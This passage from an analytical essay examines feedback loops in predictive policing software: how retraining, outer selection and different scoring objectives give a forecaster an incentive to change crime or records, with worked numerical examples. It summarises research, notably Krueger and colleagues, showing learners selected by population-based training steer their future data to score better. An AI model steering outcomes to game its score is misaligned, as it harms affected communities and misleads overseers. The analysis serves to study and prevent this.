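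Crime can also rise when the forecaster scores perfectly on the log. Suppose police have patrolled both cells for years, so the expected number of crimes per period is $0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75$. The best forecasts are the past recorded rates, 0.18 and 0.44. Police then leave cell 1 and stay in cell 2, and the expected number of crimes rises by about half, to 1.15.

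## Does retraining turn the feedback loop into an incentive?

Retraining does not by itself give the forecaster an incentive to influence crime. It lets each forecast affect the crime records used for later forecasts, which can keep patrols in the wrong places for years, but ordinary training does not reward the forecaster for this effect. An incentive can arise when one decision-maker is rewarded for results across several rounds, or when people keep the forecasters that performed best in actual use.

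### What the loop does without an incentive

Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the loop using PredPol's algorithm and police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a US non-profit, summarises their study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). The police records placed most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods, while estimates from public health and census data spread drug use over much of the city. The algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, where police had already recorded most of the offences. Lum and Isaac also simulated the extra patrols discovering more offences. Ensign and colleagues report that the forecasts then diverged substantially from estimated drug use and kept sending police back to the same places.

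The estimates assume that people commit drug offences where they live. Drug crime is also an unfavourable case for the software, because officers discover most of it themselves, unlike the burglaries and car crimes in the Los Angeles trials.

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for crimes already discovered in areas A and B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching area. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

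If both areas have the same crime rate, A's share of the patrols eventually settles at a random value. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. With more balls at the start, the final split tends to stay closer to the initial one, whether or not the initial split was right.

If the rates differ even slightly, all patrols end up in the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues use rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. When the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls and the crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

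$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

With equal numbers of balls, this is 10/21, or 47.6 percent, which is also A's share of the crime. But adding balls at this rate lowers A's share of the urn, so the police visit A less often and discover even less crime there. The difference in crime rates compounds with every round, and A's share shrinks to zero.

Residents' reports weaken this effect because they arrive whether or not police are present. Let $\lambda^*$ be A's correct share of patrols. With the weights $w_d$ and $w_r$ for discovered and reported incidents, A's share settles at

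$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2} - \sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda^*\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}{w_d\,(d_B - d_A)}$$

For rates of 10 and 11 percent and equal weights, the formula gives A 46.4 percent of patrols, close to the correct 47.6 percent. If reports have only 5 percent of the weight, A gets 29 percent. Reports reduce the runaway effect but do not eliminate it, and the distortion is large mainly for offences that officers discover themselves.

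Simulations with the Oakland data gave similar results. One compared the two regions with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the top region should have received 57 percent of the patrols, but the urn model sent all of them there when it was updated only with discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, retraining it daily on the previous 180 days of data. Its forecasts varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle at the correct share.

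Ensign and colleagues' correction filters the data before training. If police go to A on 90 percent of days, the software drops 90 percent of the incidents they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. It keeps residents' reports. With this filter, the urn settled at the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them. However, the method assumes that discoveries and reports both track true crime, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if they don't. Dispatch must also be partly random, because if police always patrolled A, the filter would discard everything they discovered there.

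The urn shows that a runaway loop can occur without an incentive, because the urn fills up by a fixed rule that doesn't optimize a score.

### The two cells under retraining

In the two-cell example, unlike in the urn, patrols affect crime. Suppose the forecast for each cell is the average of all its past records, rounded down to a multiple of 0.01, and police still patrol a cell when its forecast is 0.25 or above.

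Cell 1's log starts with 100 rounds without patrols, so its average is 0.30. If new records arrive at their expected rate, police patrol the cell for 72 rounds, until the average drops just below 0.25. They then stop, and return when the average climbs back to 0.25. Each round with a patrol adds 0.07 less to the total than is needed to keep the average at 0.25, and each round without one adds 0.05 more. These amounts balance when police patrol in 5 rounds out of 12, or about 42 percent. Chance variation changes which rounds have patrols but not their long-run share.

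The chance of a crime in cell 1 now averages 0.43, compared with 0.20 under constant patrols. The forecasts are wrong in every round, although they are close to the recorded rate when averaged over many rounds. They alternate between 0.24 and 0.25, and the average recorded rate is 0.25. But the recorded rate is 0.18 when the forecast is 0.25 and police come, and 0.30 when the forecast is 0.24 and they stay away.

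Cell 2 never switches. If police have never patrolled it, its average is 0.06, so they don't come and the average stays at 0.06. If they have always patrolled it, the average is 0.44, and they keep coming. If the history is mixed, police patrol from then on if they patrolled in at least half of the past rounds, which gives an average of at least 0.25. The average then climbs towards 0.44. Otherwise, they stay away and it sinks towards 0.06. Police could therefore patrol one of two identical cells forever and never visit the other, and the forecasts for both would be accurate.

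*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) lists several types of feedback loop, two of which match cells 1 and 2. In one, earlier decisions determine which data are available for training, as in cell 2. In the other, decisions change the outcome itself, as deterrence does in cell 1.

A forecast of 0.44 for cell 2 is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that makes itself true. King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a prediction can do so by changing either what it predicts or how people measure it. In cell 2, patrols slightly reduce crime, so the forecast comes true only because officers record more of it. In cell 1, a forecast that triggers a patrol is self-defeating because the patrol deters offenders.

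King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to correct because their mistakes are hard to see. They imagine two police captains who use the same software during a month when a bug makes its forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hot spots, where they record more crime, so the forecasts seem to work. The other captain changes which officers cover the hot spots but doesn't add patrols. She finds that the forecasts don't match the records, so she has a reason to look for the bug. The usual way to check forecasts, comparing them with what later happened, therefore works only for the second captain.

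### When the second round counts

In the two-round diagram, each forecast has its own utility. Suppose developers score both forecasts on the log:

$$U_1 = -\ell(F_1, L_0) \qquad\qquad U_2 = -\ell(F_2, L_1)$$

The first forecast can't change $L_0$, but it can change $L_1$, so it reaches the second round's utility through crime:

$$F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to L_1 \to U_2$$

A second route runs from $L_1$ through $F_2$ to $U_2$, because retraining uses the same records. If $F_1$'s utility is $U_1$ alone, neither route gives it a control incentive on crime, since it isn't optimised for $U_2$. If one decision-maker gets credit for $U_1 + U_2$, the diagram admits a control incentive on first-round crime, even though each forecast is scored on records that existed before anyone used it. This is because the records in $L_1$ are made after the first forecast is used but before the second is.

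Cell 1 shows the difference. Suppose that police have always patrolled it, so the records in $L_0$ have a rate of 0.18. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic short, that developers train and score the second forecast only on the records from the first round.

| First forecast | Patrol in round 1? | Chance of a crime in round 1 | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
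| 0.18 | no | 0.60 | 0.1476 | 0.2100 | 0.3576 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.20 | 0.1525 | 0.1476 | 0.3001 |

A forecast of 0.18 gives the lowest loss in the first round, but 0.25 gives a lower total loss over both rounds. The forecast of 0.25 is higher than the crime rate in the existing records, but it triggers a patrol, which makes crime rarer and therefore easier to predict in the second round. To check that the gain depends on this reduction in crime, we keep the forecast of 0.25 and its patrol but hold the chance of a crime at 0.60. Officers then record crimes at a rate of 0.54, the second-round loss rises to 0.2484, and the total loss is 0.4009, which is higher than with the forecast of 0.18.

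In ordinary refitting, the first training run compares 0.18 with 0.25 on the old records and chooses 0.18. The second run takes the new records as given and finds the forecast that fits them best. Neither run compares the records that would have followed a forecast of 0.18 with those that would have followed 0.25. Adding up the two losses afterwards doesn't change this unless someone uses the total to choose a forecaster.

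### Stable and optimal forecasters

Research on predictions that affect their own targets has a matching distinction. Let $\theta$ be the forecaster's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of records that results when police act on its forecasts. $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ is the expected loss of forecaster $\theta$ on records from $\mathcal{D}$. *Performative Prediction* defines two kinds of solution:

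$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})) \qquad\qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A forecaster is performatively stable if no other forecaster would better fit the records produced while it is in use. It is performatively optimal if no other forecaster would do better on the records that the other forecaster would itself produce. The search for an optimal forecaster therefore lets a candidate score better by changing the records, whereas the test for stability scores every candidate on the same records.

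Retraining looks for the first kind. If each round of training uses only the records made under the previous forecaster $\theta_k$, it computes

$$\theta_{k+1} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_k))$$

and it stops changing only at a stable point.

The table applies both definitions to the two cells, with squared error as the loss.

| | Forecast | Resulting recorded rate | Live loss | Stable? | Optimal? |
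|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.2136 | no | no |
| Cell 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.1525 | no | yes |
| Cell 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0564 | yes | yes |
| Cell 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.2464 | yes | no |

Cell 2 has two stable forecasts, and retraining can get stuck at the one with more than four times the loss of the other. Cell 1 has no stable forecast. Its optimal forecast is 0.25, which is 0.07 too high. The next refit would replace it with 0.18.

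*Performative Prediction* distinguishes learning, which lowers the live loss by fitting the current records better, from steering, which lowers it by moving the records to where they are easier to fit. Suppose police have never patrolled cell 1 and the current forecast is 0.24. Raising it to 0.25 cuts the loss on the old records from 0.2136 to 0.2125, a gain of 0.0011 from learning. The patrol that follows cuts the loss by a further 0.0600 through steering. A refit on the old records takes only the gain from learning into account.

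#### When does retraining settle?

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The patrol threshold breaks this condition. In cell 1, the recorded rate jumps from 0.30 to 0.18 at a forecast of 0.25, so no forecast matches the rate that results from it.

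There is also a condition under which repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point. It depends on how far the records shift when the model changes ($\epsilon$), how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum ($\gamma$), and how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss ($\beta$). If $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, then after $k$ rounds

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

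For squared error and a single rate, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the recorded rate has to change by less than the forecast does. The cells don't meet this condition, because moving the forecast by only 0.01, from 0.24 to 0.25, shifts the recorded rate by 0.12 in cell 1 and 0.38 in cell 2.

A gradual dispatch rule would satisfy the theorem's condition. If police patrolled each cell with a probability equal to its forecast $f$, cell 1's recorded rate would be $0.30 - 0.12f$, and retraining would settle its forecast at about 0.27. Cell 2 would have one stable forecast, at about 0.10, instead of two. A top-20 list has a sharp cut-off, so the theorem does not apply to software like PredPol.

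*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that random forecasts can also match outcomes on average despite a sharp threshold. If the forecaster gives cell 1 a forecast of 0.25 in 46 percent of rounds and 0.24 in the rest, the forecasts and the records both average about 0.245. Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can find such forecasts however sharply the outcomes react.

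Such forecasts can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it if the forecast is higher. Switching at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number matches the outcomes on average, but the expected squared error is about 0.25. No constant forecast has a larger error, and always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 has an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that algorithms of this kind lead to stable forecasts but not optimal ones.

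#### Why optimality needs experiments

An analyst can test whether a forecaster is stable using only the records made while it was in use, by refitting the model on them and seeing whether it changes. To show that a forecaster is optimal, the analyst needs to know what records every other candidate would have produced, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. For example, the log for cell 2 at a forecast of 0.44 does not show that a forecast of 0.06 would also come true, with a much smaller loss.

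An optimiser can get this information by using a causal model of policing or by trying out different forecasters, but ordinary refitting does neither. The basic version of the performative theory also assumes that the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one in use. This simplification matters for the pipeline because a log that keeps old records carries the effects of earlier forecasts forward.

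### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

People can add such experiments without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning algorithms whose outputs change their future data. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. They were concerned that changing the training process could reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stayed the same.

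They built small tests for this. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is always zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no random variation in the next step and is easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now in return for a smaller one later, much as a system would by forecasting 0.25 for cell 1 when the records indicate 0.18.

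Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the current error, passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners in parallel and, at fixed intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although each was still trained only to reduce its current error.

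A second test, in which an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, showed the same pattern. Defecting always earned more in the current step but reduced the reward in the next one. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should always have defected. It did so without the outer loop, but when they added the loop, large populations and frequent replacement often led to cooperation.

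Replacement after every single step also produced cooperation, which is surprising because the outer loop then never adds up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this results from a correlation between steps, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous step too and so tends to start from a better position. Suppose five agents all cooperate and one switches to defection. It scores highest in that step, so the outer loop copies it. In the next step, the original defector scores worst because of its own earlier defection, so the outer loop replaces it and defection never takes over. A police force that judged forecasters only on the latest month could have the same problem, because the month's records partly reflect what each forecaster did before.

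Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, can also exploit this correlation without an outer loop. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point chosen to favour that outcome. From other starting points, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed both users' interests and which users came back. They compared 20 learners with and without population-based training. With it, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When learners were compared at the same accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60 percent accuracy. Some change was built into the simulation, so the experiment provides evidence about how selection increases change, but little evidence about how much real users change.

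#### Swapping environments

As a remedy, they proposed rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner then gives up accuracy to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner takes its place, so the first learner gains no advantage in the selection. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was the setting with ten agents and replacement after every step, where cooperation still reached up to 20 percent.

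In the recommender simulation, swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable there because the copies diverged, so a recommendation that was good in one could be bad in another. Rotating crime forecasters between cities would probably have the same problem, since cities differ from the start.

These experiments used tiny models in invented environments, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be in policing. They show that selection can exploit a side effect that the training inside the loop ignores.

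### Which practices amount to outer selection?

Outer selection is any process that keeps, tunes or replaces forecasters according to their live results. It can be automatic, as in population-based training, or done by a manager who reads a report once a year. The table sorts some practices that a vendor or police force might adopt.

| Practice | Can a candidate gain by changing the records? | Outer selection? |
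|---|---|---|
| Refitting the parameters on the log every day | No, all parameter values face the same records | no |
| Comparing unused models on last year's records | No, their forecasts never reached the police | no |
| Changing the model's settings and keeping a change if next month's accuracy improves | Yes | yes |
| Running different versions in different districts and keeping the most accurate | Yes | yes |
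| Renewing a vendor's contract if its hit rate is high enough | Yes, over the length of the contract | yes |

In the last three rows, the decision is the choice of a forecaster, $M$, and a path runs from it through crime to the score:

$$M \to F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to U$$

The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on crime, even if none of the chosen forecaster's daily refits has one. The incentive can arise without anyone intending it. Whether selection favours more or less crime depends on the measure used to choose the forecaster.

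Comparing the current forecaster with a possible replacement is a less obvious case. Suppose police have patrolled cell 2 for years on a forecast of 0.44. On last year's records, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.2464, and a new model that forecasts 0.06 has a loss of 0.3908. The police force keeps the old model, although the new one would have a loss of only 0.0564 in use. Only the new model is scored on a log that its own forecasts didn't influence. The old model is scored on records produced by patrols that its forecasts prompted, so the comparison is a form of outer selection that protects self-fulfilling forecasts.

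Outer selection can be too weak to matter. It works only if the candidates differ in their effect on crime or on the records, and the results are precise enough to reveal the difference. The live comparison in the Southwest division of Los Angeles included so few crimes that luck would mostly have decided the winner. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, failures became more common with larger populations of candidates and more frequent replacement. Population-based training also copies the parameters, which gives the outer loop more control than tuning a few settings would. A police force that chooses between two products every few years applies very little selection, far less than a vendor that tests dozens of versions across its customers each month and copies the most successful ones.

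## Which objectives would create a control incentive over crime, and towards more crime or less?

An objective based on what happens after the patrols can create a control incentive over crime. Whether that incentive is towards more crime or less depends on what the objective measures. In the two-cell example, the same forecaster with the same dispatch rule can lead to 0.75 expected crimes per period under one objective and 1.15 under another.

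The forecaster is still the only decision-maker in this section, and only its utility changes. Daily refitting doesn't optimize a live score, so the calculations assume that someone chooses between forecasters by that score, as in outer selection, and finds the one that scores best.

Live objectives can aim at accuracy or at good outcomes, a distinction that *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) draws between forecasting and steering. Squared error measures accuracy, regardless of whether the outcome is good, while a loss that counts only bad outcomes depends on the forecast only through its effect on those outcomes. We can find the best decision for either kind of loss if we know how the outcome responds to each possible decision. In the two cells, we know this because the example specifies the rates of crime and recording with and without a patrol.

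### Live accuracy

When developers score the forecast by its squared error on new records, the path through crime is

$$F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to U$$

A second path, $F_1 \to P_1 \to R_1 \to U$, skips crime because patrols also affect how much of it enters the log.

The performatively optimal forecasts are 0.25 in cell 1, with an expected loss of 0.1525, and 0.06 in cell 2, with an expected loss of 0.0564. The forecast for cell 1 brings a patrol and the forecast for cell 2 keeps one away, so the same objective leads to less crime in cell 1 and slightly more in cell 2.

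The nested counterfactual tells us how much of each score depends on crime. For cell 1, we first run the model with a forecast of 0.24, which brings no patrol, and note that the chance of a crime is 0.60. We then run it again with the forecast of 0.25 and its patrol, but force crime to the level from the first run. Officers are present and 90 percent of crimes enter the log, so the recorded rate is $0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.54$. The expected loss is

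$$(0.25 - 0.54)^2 + 0.54 \times 0.46 = 0.3325$$

This is more than double the actual loss of 0.1525, so the forecaster has a control incentive over crime in cell 1. It is also higher than the loss of 0.2136 that the forecaster could get by forecasting 0.24, so attracting a patrol would be a mistake if crime did not fall.

In cell 2, the same calculation keeps the forecast at 0.06 and the cell unpatrolled, but lowers the chance of a crime to 0.55, its level under patrol. The recorded rate falls to 0.055 and the loss to 0.0520. Because the loss changes, there is by definition a control incentive over crime here too. But the extra crime is a by-product of keeping officers away, and it makes the forecaster's score slightly worse. Keeping officers away still improves the score overall, because they would discover so many offences that the records would become hard to predict.

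#### Why an honest forecast isn't always best

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. This guarantee fails when forecasts affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best expected score. This can happen even if the outcome's probability moves less than the forecast does.

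For squared error, we can work out the size of the gap. Suppose the recorded rate $r(f)$ changes smoothly with the forecast $f$, and let $r'(f)$ be its slope. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$f - r(f) = r'(f)\left(f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the amount by which the best forecast is too high. It is zero only if the forecast has no effect on the records at that point or is one half. When the best forecast is below one half, it is too high if higher forecasts lower the recorded rate, and too low if they raise it.

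Under the gradual dispatch rule, police patrol each cell with a probability equal to its forecast. The self-consistent forecast for cell 1 is about 0.27, but the best live forecast is 0.29, which leads to slightly more patrols and a recorded rate of about 0.265. The self-consistent forecast for cell 2 is about 0.10, but the loss keeps falling as the forecast falls, so the best live forecast is zero. At that forecast, the cell has a 60 percent chance of a crime and a recorded rate of 0.06.

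In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds the same pattern in a model where a forecast moves the probability of an event towards the forecast value, as in cell 2. The best-scoring forecast is too low for events with a probability below one half and too high for those above it. In a second model, where extreme forecasts move the probability back towards one half, these errors reverse direction. Chan concludes that it is hard to pick the least distorting proper scoring rule without knowing how forecasts change outcomes.

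Asking for more detailed forecasts doesn't necessarily help. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers forecasters who state a separate probability for each possible response, such as one with a patrol and one without. A correct forecast then exists even where any single probability would change the response and so make itself wrong, but the usual scoring rules still don't reliably give the correct forecast the best expected score.

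#### When accuracy favours more crime

Live accuracy can also reward more crime directly. When a forecast matches the recorded rate $r$, its expected squared error is $r(1-r)$, which is largest at $r = 1/2$. A forecaster can therefore lower its expected error by pushing the rate towards zero or one.

Suppose a third cell is a busy nightlife area, where the chance of a crime is 0.80 without a patrol and 0.50 with one. 90 percent of crimes enter the log whether or not police are there, so the recorded rate is 0.72 without a patrol and 0.45 with one. Because patrols are scarce, police send one here only if the forecast is at least 0.70.

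| Forecast | Patrol? | Chance of a crime | Recorded rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | no | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.2025 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.3100 |

The best forecast is 0.69, just low enough to keep the patrol away. If we keep this forecast but force the crime rate down to 0.50, the loss rises to 0.3051, so almost all of the advantage comes from the higher crime rate. Crime is easier to forecast in an area where it happens nearly every night than in one where it happens on half of all nights.

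This case is probably rare for forecasts of small boxes over short periods. In the US jurisdiction that Jabri studied, a listed box averaged about nine serious crimes per 1,000 day shifts. At such low rates, $r(1-r)$ almost equals $r$, so the forecaster gains from almost anything that reduces records. The incentive towards more crime could matter for forecasts of whole districts or months, where at least one crime is likely.

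### Recorded crimes in the flagged cells

Another objective is to count the recorded crimes in the places that the forecaster flags for patrol. The forecast then affects the score in two ways, by deciding which cells count and by changing the records in them:

$$F_1 \to U \qquad\qquad F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to U$$

Suppose police have one patrol and send it to whichever cell the forecaster flags. Flagging cell 1 yields 0.18 recorded crimes per period, and flagging cell 2 yields 0.44, so the forecaster flags cell 2. The expected number of true crimes is then $0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15$, compared with $0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80$ if the patrol went to cell 1.

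The forecaster flags cell 2 rather than cell 1 because patrols deter more crime in cell 1. If officers in cell 1 recorded the same share of offences but deterred nobody, the recorded rate there would be 0.54 and the forecaster would flag cell 1 instead. In cell 2, where the unpatrolled crime level is 0.60, deterrence reduces recorded crimes only from 0.48 to 0.44. This objective therefore favours places where patrols discover many offences and prevent few.

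The forecaster would choose differently on the log. If neither cell had been patrolled before, the old records would show rates of 0.30 and 0.06, and the forecaster would flag cell 1.

#### How people measure crime forecasts

This count is close to a measure The Markup has used, the share of PredPol's forecasts in Plainfield that matched a reported crime. If the number of flagged boxes is fixed, a forecaster raises this share by raising the number of recorded crimes in them. If a police force renewed contracts based on this share, it would in effect be using the objective that sends the patrol to cell 2.

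The journalists had no such effect on the software. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that they excluded every box an officer had visited, because when police visit a box and no crime follows, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the visit prevented the crime. The exclusion left enough forecasts to score in Plainfield because officers visited so few boxes, but it would have left none if they had visited every box.

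A second measure is the capture rate, the share of all recorded crimes that fall in the flagged area. "Hit rate" can mean either this share or the success rate per forecast. RAND illustrates the capture rate's weakness with an analyst who labels the entire city a risk area, so that every crime falls inside it but the police learn nothing.

The predictive accuracy index (PAI) corrects for this by dividing the capture rate by the share of the land that the forecaster flags:

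$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

Here $n$ is the number of crimes in the flagged area, $N$ is the total number of crimes, $a$ is the size of the flagged area and $A$ is the size of the whole city. Flagging the whole city gives a PAI of 1. Flagging 0.5 percent of the city and capturing 5 percent of the crimes gives a PAI of 10.

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, used the PAI in a forecasting contest in 2017. Contestants flagged parts of Portland, Oregon, for periods of one week to three months, and competed for up to $1.2 million in prizes. The institute also used an efficiency index, PEI*, which divides $n$ by the largest number of crimes anyone could have captured by flagging the same amount of land.

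Using future records doesn't by itself make the contest's scoring live. Contestants submitted their forecasts by the end of February, and the institute compared them with calls to the Portland police from March to May. The rules don't provide for Portland's officers to patrol the flagged areas. Without an arrow from the forecasts to patrols, contestants couldn't improve their scores by changing crime.

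*Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, by Mohler, who was affiliated with PredPol, and Porter, describes an entry that won 9 of the contest's 20 PAI categories. Most forecasting methods maximise likelihood, but this one chose the size and angle of its grid and learned its ranking of cells to maximise the PAI directly. It could train only on calls that had already happened, so its training created no incentive over crime either. The same training target would create one if a vendor tuned the method on results from cities that were acting on its forecasts.

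#### The same measures with a patrol in the flagged cell

The next table gives the PAI and PEI* for the two cells when the patrol goes to whichever cell the forecaster flags. The cells have equal areas. The figures use expected numbers of crimes, so they are the values the measures would approach over many periods.

| Flagged cell | Records in cell 1 | Records in cell 2 | Capture rate | PAI | PEI* | Expected true crimes |
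|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 75% | 1.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cell 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 59% | 1.19 | 1 | 1.15 |

The PAI is higher when the forecaster flags cell 1, although flagging cell 2 captures more than twice as many crimes. When the patrol is in cell 1, almost nobody reports the crimes in cell 2, so they hardly count towards the total. When the patrol is in cell 2, residents of cell 1 still report half of the crimes there, which lowers the share of the total that the forecaster captures.

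The better outcome for crime happens to result from these reporting rates. The fall in crime in cell 1 doesn't raise the PAI. If the patrol deterred nobody there, the capture rate would be $0.54 / 0.60$, or 90 percent, and the PAI would rise to 1.80.

A change in reporting can reverse the choice. Suppose residents of cell 2 report 25 percent of crimes instead of 10 percent, so that its recorded rate without a patrol is 0.15. Flagging cell 1 then captures 55 percent of recorded crimes, while flagging cell 2 still captures 59 percent. In old records from a time without patrols, cell 1 would have 67 percent of the crimes. Switching from those records to live scoring would therefore send the patrol to cell 2 instead of cell 1 and raise expected crime from 0.80 to 1.15, even though the PAI formula stays the same.

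The PEI* gives both choices a perfect score. Whichever cell the forecaster flags ends up with more records than the other, so no other choice would have captured more of those records. The index compares the forecast with the best possible map of recorded crimes, and the patrols have already changed those records.

Analysts sometimes treat the capture rate as a sign of how much crime police could prevent. *A comparative analysis to forecast apartment burglaries in Vienna, Austria*, for example, describes it as the fraction of offences that might be prevented. This makes sense when nobody has acted on the forecast. But once police act on it, each burglary they prevent inside a flagged area lowers the capture rate and makes the forecaster look worse.

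Many police forces may not calculate any of these measures. Very few of the practitioners RAND interviewed for its 2013 guide had evaluated their predictions or the police work based on them. A measure can't influence a force's choice of forecaster if the force doesn't calculate it. But a force that starts to evaluate its software, as RAND recommends, could create a control incentive if it uses live records and acts on the results.

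### Fewer recorded crimes

A police force may care less about accuracy than about whether crime falls, and its own count of recorded crimes is the easiest measure to use. The utility is then $-R_1$. As with live accuracy, the paths from the forecast to the score run through patrols and records, but here no arrow goes directly from the forecast to the score.

A patrol lowers the recorded rate in cell 1 and raises it in cell 2, so the forecaster gains by attracting police to cell 1 and keeping them away from cell 2. Expected true crime is then $0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80$. The patrols are the same as under live accuracy, which is consistent with squared error rewarding fewer records when rates are low.

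In cell 2, this objective penalises the forecaster for offences that officers discover. A police chief who read only the log would conclude that sending officers there had made crime much worse.

The forecasts also stop being informative. In cell 1, every forecast from 0.25 to 1 leads to the same patrol and the same score, so the forecaster has no incentive to report one rather than another. Officers who used the forecast to judge how dangerous a street was could be badly misled. By Kim and Perdomo's distinction, the "forecast" under this loss is an instruction about where to send police.

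### Fewer true crimes

To reward a fall in true crime, the force needs a measure that doesn't depend on police records. One option is a victim survey. If $S_1$ is the survey's estimate of crime, the path is

$$F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to S_1 \to U$$

Recorded crime no longer lies on any path to the score, so the forecaster can't gain by preventing officers from discovering offences.

Patrols lower true crime in both cells, so the best forecast for each cell is any number that triggers a patrol. Expected crime then falls to 0.75. If only one patrol were available, the best forecasts would send it to cell 1, where it prevents eight times as many crimes as in the other cell.

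Surveys are a poor substitute for records at this scale. A box of 150 by 150 metres contains few households, and most of them won't be victims of crime in a given month. A force could probably measure true crime only for whole districts over long periods, which would make it hard to tell which forecasts had helped. Victim surveys also miss offences without a direct victim, such as the drug dealing in cell 2. The force would need another source for these, such as a survey that asks residents what they see on their street.

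A survey could also distort the score if it covered only some offences. If it missed everything in cell 2, the forecaster would have no incentive to send police there, even when they had time to spare. Patrols could distort the score too, if seeing more police made people more or less willing to mention an offence to an interviewer. The diagram would then need an arrow from patrols to the survey, and the forecaster could change the score without changing crime.

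### Comparing the objectives

The table gives the results for cells 1 and 2. For comparison, the first two rows cover forecasts scored on the log, which have no control incentive.

| Objective | Path through crime to the score | Where patrols go | Expected true crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the log, no past patrols | none | cell 1 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on the log, past patrols in both cells | none | cell 2 | 1.15 |
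| Live accuracy | $F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to U$ | cell 1 | 0.80 |
| Recorded crimes in the flagged cell, one patrol | $F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to U$ | cell 2 | 1.15 |
| Live PAI, one patrol | $F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to U$ | cell 1 | 0.80 |
| Fewer recorded crimes | $F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to R_1 \to U$ | cell 1 | 0.80 |
| Fewer true crimes | $F_1 \to P_1 \to C_1 \to S_1 \to U$ | both cells | 0.75 |

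A control incentive over crime can be towards more crime or less. Four of the objectives share the same path through crime, but one of them sends the patrol to a different cell from the other three. The diagram doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't show whether a higher $R_1$ raises or lowers the score.

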